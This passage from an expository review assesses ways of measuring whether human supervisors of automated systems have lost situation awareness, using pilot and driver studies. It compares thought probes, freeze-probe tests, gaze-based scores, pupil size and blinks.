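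Other, less direct evidence links unrelated thought to trouble in supervising automation. For the doctoral thesis *Mind wandering dynamic in automated environments*, Gouraud (2018) surveyed pilots and found that those who reported more unrelated thought also reported more problems with their autopilots. The pilots reported both from memory, so those more willing to admit to one may simply be more willing to admit to the other.

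No published experiment appears to have given the same supervisors both thought probes and a freeze-probe test such as SAGAT. This is the main gap in the evidence. Without such an experiment, nobody can say how often supervisors who report unrelated thoughts have lost track of the process. Researchers still present the connection as a possibility. For example, *Driven to Distraction* (2024), which studied 14 people during a simulated automated drive through New York City, says that unrelated thought "may" make it harder for drivers to regain situation awareness.

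An experiment to fill the gap could add a thought probe to each freeze in a SAGAT test, before the factual questions. Questions about facts that had changed in the last minute or so should be scored separately from questions about facts that had stayed the same. If unrelated thought stops people from updating their picture of the situation, supervisors who report it should do worse mainly on the changed facts. If they do equally badly on both kinds, they may have had a poor picture before their thoughts drifted, or tiredness may be affecting everything they do.

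Collecting enough data would be slow. If a supervisor had unrelated thoughts at 36 percent of freezes, the rate among Casner and Schooler's monitoring pilots, an hour with about 20 freezes would give about seven during unrelated thought. Repeatedly asking supervisors about their thoughts might also make them monitor more carefully. To check for this, the researchers could ask one group only the factual questions and compare its scores with those of a group asked both kinds.

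## Asking supervisors what they are thinking about

An experiment that combines thought probes with factual questions depends on accurate answers to the probes. Researchers can check a pilot's answer about altitude against the simulator, but they have no record of the pilot's thoughts to check a probe answer against. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether reports of unrelated thought go along with other signs of inattention, and whether anything besides the thoughts can change the reports.

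### How a thought probe works

A thought probe uses a voice, a tone or a screen to prompt supervisors to report only what they were thinking just before it. Probes should come at unpredictable times so that supervisors can't prepare for them. Researchers differ widely in how often they use them. Casner and Schooler probed pilots about every two minutes. Kane, Smeekens and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*, probed students 45 times during a word task lasting about 20 minutes, or roughly once every 27 seconds.

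The experimenter told these students to describe what they had been thinking just before the screen appeared and not to reconstruct earlier thoughts, so they had little to remember. The instructions also said that thinking about other things was perfectly normal, which should make such thoughts easier to admit.

Small changes in wording can change people's answers. Kane and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who were asked whether they had been "mind-wandering" reported unrelated thoughts on 34 percent of probes, while those who were asked whether they had been on task reported them on 23 percent. Rates from studies that worded their probes differently are therefore hard to compare.

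The answer options also affect what people report, especially when they are thinking about their own performance. An air traffic controller who worries about having a bad day is thinking about the job but not about the aircraft. Kane and colleagues gave one group of students a list of topics that included their performance and the difficulty of the task, and gave another group the same list without that option. In the second of two tasks, students without the option reported thinking about the task on 52 percent of probes, compared with 36 percent for students with it. The two groups reported unrelated thoughts about equally often, on 47 and 45 percent of probes. People who cannot report worrying about their performance mostly seem to call it thinking about the task, so a yes-or-no probe could count the worried controller as attentive.

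Some probes ask for a rating instead, typically from 1 (completely on-task) to 5 (completely off-task). *Measuring mind wandering with experience sampling during task performance* found that scales and lists of several categories gave more information about how prone a person is to unrelated thought than a simple split into on-task and off-task. In data from Kane and colleagues, however, the full scale predicted other measures no better than a simple split, and students often seemed to choose the middle of the scale because they were unsure. The two analyses used different statistical methods, and both were mainly about differences between people. A rating of 2 or 3 seems to add little when judging a particular moment, because response times became significantly more variable than at a rating of 1 only when students chose 4 or 5.

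### Lapses people do not notice

Researchers can also ask people to press a button whenever they notice that their thoughts have drifted. This method misses lapses that people don't notice, which a probe can detect.

People can have a thought without noticing that they are having it. A supervisor planning a vacation is aware of the vacation but may not notice that they have stopped following the display. Psychologists call this awareness of one's own thoughts meta-awareness, and people have it only from time to time. Most readers have reached the bottom of a page and realized that they took in none of it.

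Zedelius and colleagues showed this in 2014 using simple children's stories, in which they rearranged the nouns in some sentences to make nonsense. Participants had to report when the text stopped making sense, and they sometimes read on for several sentences before they noticed. The researchers asked some people what they were thinking about after they had read several nonsense sentences without reporting them, and asked others at random times. The first group was more than twice as likely to say they had been thinking about something unrelated without realizing it.

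A button for reporting one's own lapses would therefore be least useful to the supervisors who most need it. The number of presses is also ambiguous, because a supervisor who presses more often may be drifting more or may just be better at noticing. Combining the button with probes helps to distinguish the two. If someone is off task when probed and has not pressed the button, they probably had not noticed the lapse. Alternatively, the probe can include a second question about whether the person already knew their thoughts had drifted.

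### How much a set of answers reveals

Suppose a supervisor answers 20 probes and reports unrelated thoughts in 7 of them. The best estimate is that the supervisor's thoughts were elsewhere 35 percent of the time, but with only 20 answers, the 95 percent confidence interval (a range calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95 times in 100) runs from about 18 to 57 percent. If 80 probes gave the same 35 percent, the range would narrow to about 25 to 46 percent, but at one probe every two minutes this would take 2 hours and 40 minutes. Both ranges are optimistic because they are calculated as if each answer were independent of the one before, while a tired or bored supervisor is likely to give similar answers several times in a row.

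The percentage also does not show how long each lapse lasted. Over an hour, 35 percent could mean 21 lapses of one minute or 63 lapses of 20 seconds. Longer lapses would usually leave more time for the process to change unnoticed.

Probes are even less informative about individual lapses. If researchers divide a session into two-minute periods and put one probe at a random moment in each, a 20-second lapse fills a sixth of its period, so probes miss about five out of six such lapses. They catch about half of one-minute lapses. The lapses that probes catch are therefore longer, on average, than lapses overall.

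### Comparing reports with behavior

Kane and colleagues recruited 1,108 students at two universities in North Carolina and analyzed data from 1,067 of them. In the first task, the students pressed a key when they saw the name of an animal and held back when they saw vegetable names, which appeared on 11 percent of trials. In the second, they reported which way an arrow pointed while ignoring the symbols around it.

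The students answered one of four types of probe. Two groups chose from the lists of topics, with or without the option about performance. A third group said whether they had been on task, off task on purpose or off task unintentionally, and a fourth used the five-point scale. For the scale, the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as unrelated thought, because this cutoff gave a rate close to the other groups' in the word task. The results for three of the groups were as follows:

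| What the probe asked about | Unrelated thought, word task | Unrelated thought, arrow task | Held back correctly before on-task reports | Held back correctly before unrelated-thought reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic (with performance option) | 52% | 45% | 60% | 49% |
| Intention | 49% | 34% | 70% | 42% |
| Degree (1 to 5) | 48% | 31% | 68% | 39% |

Students who reported more unrelated thought in one task tended to report more in the other too, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.65. This could partly reflect habits of answering, since someone who readily admits to drifting will do so in both tasks. Response times are more convincing evidence. In the four key presses before a report of unrelated thought, the standard deviation of response times was 12 to 16 milliseconds higher, on average, than before an on-task report. The difference was similar for all three types of probe. People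 are unlikely to notice such a small change, so they probably did not base their answers on it.

Errors are much easier to notice, and the probes gave different results for them. Students who reported the topic of their thoughts held back correctly 11 percentage points less often before reports of unrelated thought than before on-task reports. In the other two groups, the gap was 27 and 29 points. Kane and colleagues suspect that questions about intention and degree lead people to judge their thoughts by whether they have just made a mistake. The groups' answers are not fully comparable, however, because only the first group could report thinking about their performance. Errors also had ample opportunity to influence the answers, because every probe in the word task came right after a vegetable.

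Kane and colleagues also cite studies in which reports of unrelated thought were associated with undetected errors and with poor understanding of a text, where readers get little indication of how well they are doing, so performance cues cannot easily explain the whole connection. But among hundreds of articles on the subject, Kane and colleagues found fewer than a dozen studies that set out to test whether probes are valid. *Can research participants comment authoritatively*, one of the studies that examined the accuracy of the answers, found that the link between reports and performance varied with how confident people were in their reports, so researchers lose information when they treat every answer as equally reliable.

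A broader review, *The Relative Accuracy of Different Methods for Measuring Mind Wandering Subtypes* (Nazari, Fitzgerald and Kazemi, 2025), screened 1,502 studies and included 555, but did not establish how accurate probes are. The most common methods were questionnaires and experience sampling, which includes thought probes. Nazari and colleagues judged these well suited to realistic settings but vulnerable to self-report bias. They found brain imaging more objective but expensive and far from everyday conditions, and behavioral tasks insensitive to spontaneous unrelated thought. Despite its title, the review grouped its evidence by theme, so it could not give an error rate for probes. Nazari and colleagues recommend combining self-reports with behavioral and physiological measures. That could help if the measures tend to be wrong at different times, but there would still be no certain record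 of a person's thoughts to check the combined result against.

### Judging thoughts by performance

Two papers published in 2025 tested directly whether people infer their thoughts from how well they seem to be doing. In *Introspective Access or Retrospective Inference?*, participants did a visual metronome task. In a version described on Gorilla, a platform for online experiments, people press the spacebar in time with a gray square that appears on the screen. In the first experiment, 40 people received false feedback about their performance. They were more likely to report thoughts unrelated to the task after being told they were wrong than after being told they were right, regardless of their actual performance.

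In the second experiment, with 111 people, the researchers replaced the false feedback with secret delays to some of the targets, which made people seem out of sync with them. Participants reported unrelated thoughts more often after these delays than after ordinary trials. In both experiments, people who said they had been on task were less confident about it when the feedback or the delay falsely suggested that they had done badly.

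The other paper, *Mind-Wandering or Task-Unrelated Thought Reports May Be a Response to Performance* (2025), tried to force real errors. In an online version of the digit task, 395 students saw the digits 0 to 9 repeated in order and again pressed a key for every digit except 3. After 160 digits, the task stopped and they rated what they had been thinking about during the last one, from 0 (entirely the task) to 100 (entirely something else). For one group, the last digit was the 0 they expected. For another, it was an unexpected 3, and about 80 percent of them pressed the key by mistake, compared with 22 percent of a group that saw the 3 in its usual place.

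The students who saw the unexpected 3 gave an average rating of 49.4, compared with 40.3 for those who saw the expected 0. The researchers assigned students to the groups at random, and the task was identical up to the last digit, so differences in earlier thoughts are unlikely to explain the result. The effect was small and uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.7 to 17.5 points. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the error from that of surprise at the unexpected digit.

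In the same experiment, about 73 percent of the students shown the unexpected 3 could name the digit afterwards, whether or not they had pressed the key. Pressing the key therefore did not indicate that a student had failed to see the digit.

The paper concludes that probing people after the fact is a poor way to study how their thoughts affect performance. This criticism is fair for studies that probe people right after obvious mistakes, but it matters less when supervisors monitor a quiet process, because they get little indication of how they are doing. In Gouraud and colleagues' experiment on automated steering, for example, performance was nearly perfect, so participants noticing their own errors cannot easily explain why unrelated thought increased under automation. Answers given just after an alarm, a missed callout or a takeover are less trustworthy, and researchers should analyze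 them separately.

Leaving out feedback does not entirely remove the problem. The hidden delays influenced reports even though nobody told participants they had done badly. A supervisor who has heard no alarm may still realize they cannot remember the last fuel reading and conclude that their mind had wandered. Their answer to the thought probe would then depend partly on what they knew about the process, so thought probes and freeze-probe tests would correlate more strongly than thoughts and awareness actually do. Asking about thoughts before the factual questions should reduce this effect, though supervisors may learn after a few freezes to expect both kinds of question.

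### Reluctance to admit a lapse

A student loses nothing by admitting to daydreaming in a dull experiment, but a pilot or plant operator may worry that an employer will learn of the answer. When a great deal is at stake, a supervisor's own account can be unreliable, whether from reluctance or poor memory. The Tempe operator, for example, reported using the driving system's tablet, but the system's data contradicted this.

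Experiments have found little sign that people hide unrelated thoughts, but none involved people whose jobs were at risk. In one that Kane and colleagues describe, researchers told readers that an eye tracker would verify their reports, and these readers reported as much unrelated thought as a comparison group. In another, people who first did a word exercise meant to make them think about honesty reported less unrelated thought than others. This would suggest that people normally exaggerate their lapses, but Kane and colleagues are skeptical, partly because other researchers had failed to replicate the finding on which the exercise was based.

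The paper on forced errors suggests that people may blame a mistake on a wandering mind because distraction sounds better than incompetence. A pilot might then underreport unrelated thoughts during a smooth flight and overreport them after a missed callout, which would make mind wandering and mistakes seem more closely connected than they are. Researchers can promise confidentiality, but an employer who uses probes during real work would find it harder to convince staff that their answers have no consequences.

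### How probing changes the task

Asking people about their thoughts can also change how they perform. In *Mind-Wandering and Driving*, Walker and Trick had 63 licensed student drivers follow another car on two simulated highway drives of about 30 minutes each. Six times during each drive, a recorded voice asked one group, "Are you thinking about driving?", and they pressed a button for yes or no. The other group drove without interruption and estimated afterwards how much of the time their minds had wandered. Near the end of each drive, the car ahead braked unexpectedly.

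The drivers who answered probes reported unrelated thoughts roughly 15 percentage points more often, yet they lifted their foot off the gas about 390 milliseconds sooner. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 35 feet in that time. They also braked about 387 milliseconds sooner, though this difference was not statistically significant. Speed, following distance and lane keeping did not differ between the groups.

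Walker and Trick suggest that the probes may have interrupted long stretches of unrelated thought before those thoughts did much harm. Alternatively, the drivers without probes may have had more unrelated thoughts than they noticed or remembered, which would explain both their lower estimates and their slower reactions. Consistent with the first explanation, among drivers who had scored low on a test of sustained attention, those with probes lifted their foot about 670 milliseconds sooner than those without. Among high scorers, the two groups did not differ significantly. Probes may therefore help most the people whose attention is most likely to drift. However, the samples were small, and these students were driving the car themselves, so supervisors of automation might react differently.

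How often researchers ask may also affect the answers. Of three studies that Kane and colleagues describe, two found that people reported fewer unrelated thoughts when probed more often, and one found no difference. A study that probes supervisors often may therefore underestimate how much their thoughts drift without probes.

### Research tool or alarm

Researchers can still use probes to compare two versions of an automated system if the wording and timing are the same and errors and reluctance affect both versions about equally. They can also use the answers as labels for training a detector, but the detector will learn the errors in the answers too.

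Probes would be impractical as an alarm during real work. To catch every 20-second lapse, a system would have to ask a question at least every 20 seconds, or 180 times an hour. If each question and answer took five seconds, the supervisor would spend 15 minutes of every hour on them. The question itself would also tend to bring the supervisor's attention back, so an alarm triggered by the answer would come too late to add much. Nor would the alarm sound for a crew like Eastern's, who were thinking about the aircraft the whole time.

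## Comparing where supervisors look with what the system does

Unlike a thought probe, an eye-tracker can record where a supervisor is looking many times a second without interrupting the task. But gaze alone reveals little about situation awareness, because the value of a glance at the fuel gauge depends on the state of the fuel supply at the time. De Winter and colleagues therefore proposed comparing eye movements with the state of the task. They point out that frequent eye movements may indicate high awareness when there are many relevant objects to check, and distraction when there are few.

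### From camera images to glances

Eye-trackers commonly shine infrared light at the eyes and film them. In each image, software finds the pupil and the light's reflection on the cornea, the clear front of the eye. The reflection's position relative to the pupil changes as the eye turns. To calibrate the system, the supervisor looks at several known points, and the software works out how the images relate to them. It can then estimate gaze direction from each new image.

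The software next separates fixations, when the eyes rest on something, from saccades, the quick jumps between fixations, usually by eye speed. Qu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Will You Be Aware?*, counted eye movements slower than 30 degrees per second as part of a fixation when the head was fairly still. They raised the limit to 100 degrees per second when the head was moving, because the eyes must then turn to stay on the same object.

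Researchers draw an area around each instrument and record which area each fixation falls in, so a small measurement error can assign a fixation to the wrong instrument. In *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting in an Aircraft Cockpit*, Schwerd and Schulte measured an average error of 1.04 degrees after calibration in a flight simulator, which is about 1.3 centimeters on a display 70 centimeters away. Their instruments were far enough apart that this mattered little, but they warn that indicators in real cockpits are close together. On the road, the areas also move, so a system has to know where the other cars and pedestrians are at each moment.

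Eye trackers sometimes fail to detect the eyes. In *Adaptive automation*, a study of visually distracted driving, this seemed to happen more with some drivers than with others. A detector that treats missing data as a sign of looking away would raise more false alarms for those drivers.

### The visual sampling score

The visual sampling score is the share of relevant events that the supervisor looked at. De Winter and colleagues count an event as looked at if the supervisor fixated on its location within half a second before or after it.

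Suppose a supervisor watches three gauges for 20 seconds. The supervisor looks at fuel for the first 4 seconds, at pressure until 9 seconds, at temperature until 12 seconds, and at pressure again until the end. Five readings cross a limit in that time:

| Time of event | Gauge | Gaze at that moment | Looked at within half a second? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 s | Fuel | Fuel | Yes |
| 6.0 s | Temperature | Pressure | No |
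| 9.3 s | Pressure | Temperature | Yes |
| 10.5 s | Temperature | Temperature | Yes |
| 15.0 s | Fuel | Pressure | No |

The score is three out of five, or 60 percent. It would be 40 percent if an event counted only when the supervisor was looking at the right instrument as it happened, because the supervisor looked away from the pressure gauge 0.3 seconds before the third event. Total looking time would give a different impression, since the supervisor spent 65 percent of the time looking at the pressure gauge, where only one of the five events took place.

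Someone still has to decide which events are relevant, just as someone has to choose the questions for a freeze-probe test. Researchers can list the events in advance in a laboratory, but in a car the list would have to come from maps and sensors, possibly the same sensors that the automation uses. If so, the score would leave out any hazard that the automation had failed to recognize, which is where a supervisor is needed most.

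### Watching six dials

De Winter and colleagues tested the score on 86 university students. Each student watched seven 90-second videos of six dials, with their head held still by a support. The pointers moved at random, some much faster than others, and together crossed a marked threshold about once a second. The students pressed the space bar whenever they saw a crossing. After each video the screen went blank, and they drew the position of every pointer on paper. They also said which dial's pointer had crossed last and which would cross next.

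Across all the students, the videos produced 52,627 crossings with usable data:

| | Student looked at the dial | Student did not look at the dial |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed the space bar | 20,839 (61%) | 5,208 (28%) |
| Did not press | 13,445 (39%) | 13,135 (72%) |

Students were clearly more likely to detect a crossing if they looked at it, but the correlation across individual crossings was only 0.31. An alarm that sounded whenever a student failed to look at a crossing would have caught 13,135 of the 26,580 crossings that students missed, a hit rate of 49 percent. It would also have sounded for 5,208 of the 26,047 that they detected, a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. De Winter and colleagues accept that so many errors may rule out real-time use for now, but they expect that using the timing of glances would help.

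The correlation across students was much higher, at 0.78. Each student's scores were averages over roughly 600 crossings, so luck on any one crossing had little effect. A manager could use a correlation this strong to identify who tends to monitor well, but an alarm has to judge single moments, so the relevant correlation is 0.31.

Freeze-probe scores did much worse. Students placed the pointer on the correct side of the threshold for 57.7 percent of the dials, where guessing would give 50 percent, and these scores had a correlation of only 0.20 with the number of crossings they detected. De Winter and colleagues conclude that eye movements are a more effective measure of awareness.

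However, the comparison put the freeze-probe test at a disadvantage. Each student's score came from 42 dials. If every student had had the same 57.7 percent chance of getting each dial right, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 7.6 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 8.6. Most of the differences between students were therefore probably noise, which would keep the scores from correlating strongly with any other measure. De Winter and colleagues also acknowledge that people would probably remember more about a process that meant something to them, such as a power plant.

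Detecting a crossing also probably falls short of situation awareness, because it shows perception at most. The dials represented nothing, so the students had nothing to understand, and the pointers moved randomly, which gave them little basis for anticipating the next crossing. When they tried, they were right 17.1 percent of the time, almost exactly what guessing among six dials would give. The experiment shows that gaze helps predict whether someone will respond to a visible change, which is only part of what a supervisor needs to do.

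The key presses are an imperfect record even of perception. Students used one key for all six dials, so a press meant for one dial could count as detecting a crossing on another. Such presses may explain some of the 5,208 detections without a look, and peripheral vision may explain others. In the 13,445 cases where students looked but did not press in time, they may have missed the crossing or responded too slowly.

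### Looking without seeing or understanding

According to Mumaw and Billman in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, gaze data can mislead in two ways. A person's attention may not be where they are looking, and a person who attends to a display may not understand it.

Task-unrelated thought is one cause of the first problem, but thinking about the task can also cause it, as when a pilot stares at a display while working out a complicated radio instruction. People who are concentrating on one thing may fail to see something else in the same place, which is called inattentional blindness. In a 1999 experiment by Simons and Chabris, almost half of the people following part of the action in a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Mumaw and Billman give a real example from the crash of Spanair flight 5022, in which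 the crew's visual check before takeoff did not catch that the flaps were in the wrong position.

The opposite error also occurs. Pilots can pick up a fast-moving altitude reading, or what their colleague is doing, from the corner of an eye, but an eye-tracker would record that they had not looked.

The second problem, which is more serious for detecting a loss of situation awareness, is that supervisors can look at a display showing the wrong mode and still not act. Mumaw and Billman describe a 2007 simulator experiment by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, in which 20 pilots flew a Boeing 747-400. During cruise, the researchers put the automation into VNAV ALT, a mode in which the aircraft would not begin its descent at the planned point. Four pilots made sure that the correct mode was on before that point. Of the other 16, nine looked at the display showing the wrong mode and did nothing. Many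 of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

An alarm that went off when a pilot had not looked at the mode display could have caught at most seven of those 16 pilots. The other nine had looked, so they would have seemed attentive. They may not have registered which mode was on, or they may have read it correctly without knowing what that mode would do. Gaze data cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the researchers also asked pilots how each mode behaves.

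Mumaw and Billman suggest that correct control actions may be the best evidence of awareness, because a pilot who fixes the mode in time has probably seen the problem and understood it. Inaction doesn't show that a pilot was unaware, since it could result from a failure at any stage. Gaze data, despite their limits, can help identify that stage. If the pilot never looked at the mode display, the failure probably began with perception. If the pilot did look, investigators should ask what the pilot thought the display meant.

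### Measuring how outdated a supervisor's picture is

The visual sampling score counts every missed event equally, whether the change lasts or soon reverses. Schwerd and Schulte proposed a measure, awareness deviation, that reflects how far the process has moved since the supervisor last looked.

Their system assumes that a pilot knows the value an instrument showed when the pilot last fixated it, and compares that value with the current one. If *d* is the difference and *c* is a difference large enough to matter for the task, then:

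awareness deviation = 1 − e^(−|*d*|/*c*)

The result is 0 when nothing has changed and approaches 1 as the difference grows. For speed, Schwerd and Schulte set *c* at 30 knots. If the pilot last saw 300 knots, the deviation is 0.39 at 315 knots, 0.63 at 330 and 0.86 at 360. A computer voice named the neglected value when the deviation stayed above 0.6 (a difference of about 27 knots) for two seconds.

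This measure is closer to the definition of lost awareness than a record of looking away. A pilot who ignores the altimeter for ten minutes gets a deviation of zero in level flight but a large one during a descent. Schwerd and Schulte acknowledge that the measure covers only perception. For example, the nine pilots who looked at the wrong mode on the 747 would all have had a deviation of zero.

Schwerd and Schulte tried the system with 10 pilots in a fast-jet simulator, where simulated gusts disturbed altitude or speed about 3.5 times a minute. In a half-hour session without alerts, pilots with a higher average awareness deviation made larger errors in holding their target altitude (a correlation of 0.88) and speed (0.75). Some correlation was almost guaranteed, because if a pilot last saw the aircraft on target and a gust then moves it, the awareness deviation and the flying error both grow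 as the aircraft moves off target, until the pilot looks again.

In a second session with alerts, speed errors fell significantly. Altitude errors also fell and route errors rose, but neither change was statistically significant. The average time before pilots looked at a new message fell from 7.9 to 3.2 seconds, mainly because very long delays disappeared. All the pilots flew the session with alerts second, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

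The pilots reported little trust in the alerts, partly because some came when the aircraft was within its limits. The system checks only whether a value has changed since the pilot last looked, so it can raise an alert about a change that the pilot expected. At 300 knots, for example, an aircraft covers about 3 kilometers in 20 seconds, the distance that Schwerd and Schulte chose as *c* for the route. A pilot who knows roughly where the aircraft will be in 20 seconds does not need to watch the map all that time. Schwerd and Schulte suggest a longer delay before alerts about predictable changes. Comparing the current value with the one the pilot should expect might work better, but it would require a model of what each pilot anticipates.

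### Learning to predict awareness from gaze

Qu and colleagues trained a model, rather than choosing a formula, to recognize the gaze patterns of people who go on to miss something. Their participants practiced resuscitation on a mannequin while wearing an augmented-reality headset, which adds virtual images to the wearer's view. The headset showed them how deep and fast their chest compressions were. After 30 to 40 seconds, the mannequin began to "bleed" in one trial and "vomit" in another. The headset then dimmed the view, and participants answered questions about what they had seen, what it meant and what they planned to do.

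The researchers labeled awareness as good if participants saw the incident, understood it and had a sensible plan that matched what they did. Data from 30 people, with two incidents each, gave 36 good labels and 24 poor ones. The researchers dropped a third incident, the arrival of a virtual ambulance, because most participants took the siren to mean the trial was over.

In the 21 seconds before an incident, people who went on to show good awareness made larger and faster saccades and spent a smaller share of their fixation time on the virtual images. Qu and colleagues divided those 21 seconds into overlapping seven-second windows. They trained a neural network on the fixations in each window, including how close together they were in time and space, to predict which windows came from trials with poor awareness.

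In a person-independent test, on people whose data was not used in training, 83.0 percent of the network's predictions were correct. Always predicting good awareness would have been correct about 58 percent of the time, and a much simpler statistical model using summaries of gaze reached 76.4 percent. The network's average hit rate for poor awareness was 84.5 percent, and its other results imply a false-alarm rate of roughly 16 to 18 percent. These figures are encouraging, but they are uncertain because the many overlapping windows came from only 60 trials.

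The labels were better than those in most gaze studies because they included what people understood. But 19 of the 24 "poor" labels went to people who had not perceived the incident, and only five went to people who saw it and then misunderstood it or responded badly. The network therefore learned mainly to predict whether people would notice something, and there is little evidence that it could recognize someone who notices but misunderstands.

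The network used only gaze data from before the incident, when there was nothing yet for people to miss. It can therefore identify people who are at risk of missing the next event, which might allow an early warning, but it cannot tell whether someone has already lost awareness. The participants were also doing physical work, so the patterns may differ in people who sit and watch an automated process. Even within the study, some taller participants kept good awareness while barely moving their eyes, perhaps because they could see more of the scene at once.

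### Crashing with eyes on the road

Drivers can look at a hazard and still hit it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports a study of 106 drivers on a test track in Sweden. The drivers supervised a car that steered, kept its speed and followed another car almost perfectly for 30 minutes. The car in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary inflatable car or garbage bag. The automation braked for 30 of the drivers. It did nothing for the other 76, and 21 of them (28 percent) crashed.

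All 76 drivers had been told about the system's limits and their duty to intervene, and most had attended a training session that covered obstacles the car would not detect. They also received reminders if they looked away from the road too much. Thirty drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, yet nine of them crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who were allowed to take their hands off. Seven of the nine had their hands on the wheel shortly before they crashed.

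In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2020) used video of the same 76 drivers to time each reaction. The object first came into view about 11 seconds before the car would reach it, disappeared behind the car in front, and reappeared with about 3 seconds left. Drivers who crashed were generally later at every step, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking, and some never touched the wheel. The rule about keeping hands on the wheel did not affect how drivers responded.

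Almost all the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. They rated their trust after the event, so the crash may have influenced their answers, but a crash would more likely lower trust than raise it. The drivers who crashed could see an obstacle ahead but wrongly predicted what the car would do about it.

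This does not account for every crash. Ten of the 21 drivers said that they had not noticed the object until the car in front swerved, even though they had been looking toward it along the road when it first came into view. Noticing it late probably left them less time to respond. Looking away was also relevant. In the last of the three experiments, 38 percent of the drivers who crashed glanced away from the road at some point in the final five seconds, compared with 7 percent of those who avoided the object.

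The exact crash rate may not apply to ordinary roads. All the drivers worked for Volvo, the track was almost empty, and members of the research team sat in the car. Some drivers who crashed said hitting the object in a controlled test would probably not have been dangerous. A driver who believed that might wait longer to intervene than they would on a highway.

Simulator studies also suggest that looking at a hazard and responding to it are partly separate. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people supervising automated steering and speed control made their first maneuver significantly later than manual drivers. The only significant difference in when the two groups first looked at a hazard may have been due to chance. Louw et al. (2016) used on-screen fog and extra tasks to vary how engaged 75 drivers were before a critical event. This affected where the drivers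 first looked when asked to attend to the event, but the differences disappeared within a second, and the groups did not differ in how their encounters ended.

Gaze may be more informative over a whole drive than at the moment of danger. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) looked for warning signs in the full 30 minutes for 54 of the test-track drivers. Those who went on to crash tended to look at the road ahead too little, keep their gaze unusually concentrated on the center of the road, or respond slowly to reminders. An algorithm that combined all three patterns was very good at separating the drivers who crashed from those who did not. The algorithm needs testing on other drivers and hazards, but the result suggests that people who expect the car to cope may reveal this in how they watch the road, well before they have to act.

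## Pupils, blinks and eye movements as signs of disengagement

A system that compares a supervisor's gaze with events needs a running record of what the process is doing. A camera can measure pupil size, blinks and the general pattern of eye movements without such a record. If these measures changed reliably when attention turned inward, the same detector could work in a cockpit, a car or a control room. However, it would detect only a change in the person, and researchers would have to show separately that people in that state had lost track of the process.

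### How the eyes might reveal a lapse

Pupils mainly regulate how much light enters the eye, but they also change with physical and mental state. The part of the nervous system that prepares the body for action widens them, and the part that promotes rest narrows them, so they tend to shrink as people become drowsy. Mental effort also widens them. In *Catching Mind Wandering With Pupillometry*, Pelagatti, Blini and Vannucci (2024) describe an experiment in which pupils dilated more for harder arithmetic problems. A supervisor's pupils might therefore be small during a vague daydream and large during an anxious calculation about money, though both thoughts are unrelated to the task.

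Eye-tracking software measures the pupil's diameter in each image. Researchers either average it over several seconds to get the tonic size or look for phasic responses, which are brief changes after a particular event. Human pupils range from about 2 to 8 millimeters across, but most phasic responses barely reach 0.1 millimeters.

A typical adult blinks about 12 times a minute, and each blink lasts a third of a second, according to *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* (2026), so the eyes are closed for about four seconds a minute. Blinks also briefly reduce activity in the brain areas that process vision. A supervisor who blinked more while absorbed in thought would therefore take in less of the display. People often blink less when a task is visually demanding, and they tend to blink more often and for longer as they tire. Tired people may also lower their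 eyelids, which software can detect by measuring the gap between the lids.

Someone who stops searching a display might make fewer saccades and hold each fixation longer. Researchers can measure both without knowing what the person is looking at.

### Supervising a reliable and an unreliable autopilot

In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, Gouraud and colleagues tested several of these measures on 16 volunteers. They reused the automated task from their earlier steering experiment, in which people acknowledged each maneuver and stepped in if the autopilot turned the wrong way. Each volunteer did two sessions of about 50 minutes on separate days. The autopilot faced 67 groups of obstacles per session and chose the wrong side 27 times in one session and 5 times in the other.

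At each thought probe, the volunteers also rated their trust in the autopilot and the mental demand of the task from 1 to 5. Average trust was 3.82 for the reliable autopilot and 2.93 for the unreliable one. Unrelated thoughts rose from 30 percent of answers in the first ten minutes to 47 percent in the last ten, regardless of which autopilot people supervised. Trust ratings did not predict unrelated thoughts, although Gouraud and colleagues point out that complacency may take longer to develop than the time these novices spent with the autopilot.

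The eye measures came from the ten seconds before each probe:

| Measure | Attention on the task | Unrelated thought | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil diameter | 3.93 mm | 3.75 mm | Yes |
| Blinks per minute | 4.8 | 6.6 | Yes |
| Saccades per second | 2.25 | 2.16 | No |
| Average fixation | 0.65 s | 0.56 s | No |

Researchers often express such differences as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Gouraud and colleagues reported a *d* of 0.30 for pupils and 0.11 for blinks. Their published averages suggest a value closer to 0.2 for blinks, which is still small. The same team also found smaller pupils during unrelated thought in its earlier comparison of manual and automated steering, *Dynamic of mind wandering within automated environments* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2019).

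The researchers measured pupils only while people were looking at the main screen, so the result is not simply due to people looking away at something brighter. They also excluded periods when people clicked a button. Tiredness is harder to rule out, because unrelated thoughts were most common late in each session, when people were probably also drowsier.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether the volunteers lost track of the aircraft. They corrected about 87 percent of the unreliable autopilot's mistakes and 92 percent of the reliable one's. (The paper appears to swap the two sessions' performance figures, since it reports an average of 23 caught mistakes in the session that had only 5.) Every thought report that closely followed a required action came after a corrected mistake, so the researchers could not test whether unrelated thought or small pupils were associated with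 missed mistakes.

Volunteers rated the task as less demanding when they reported unrelated thoughts (*d* = 0.43). Gouraud and colleagues suggest that the volunteers may have been working from an outdated picture of the situation. That is possible, but the ratings measure only how hard the task felt.

### Long waits and long sessions

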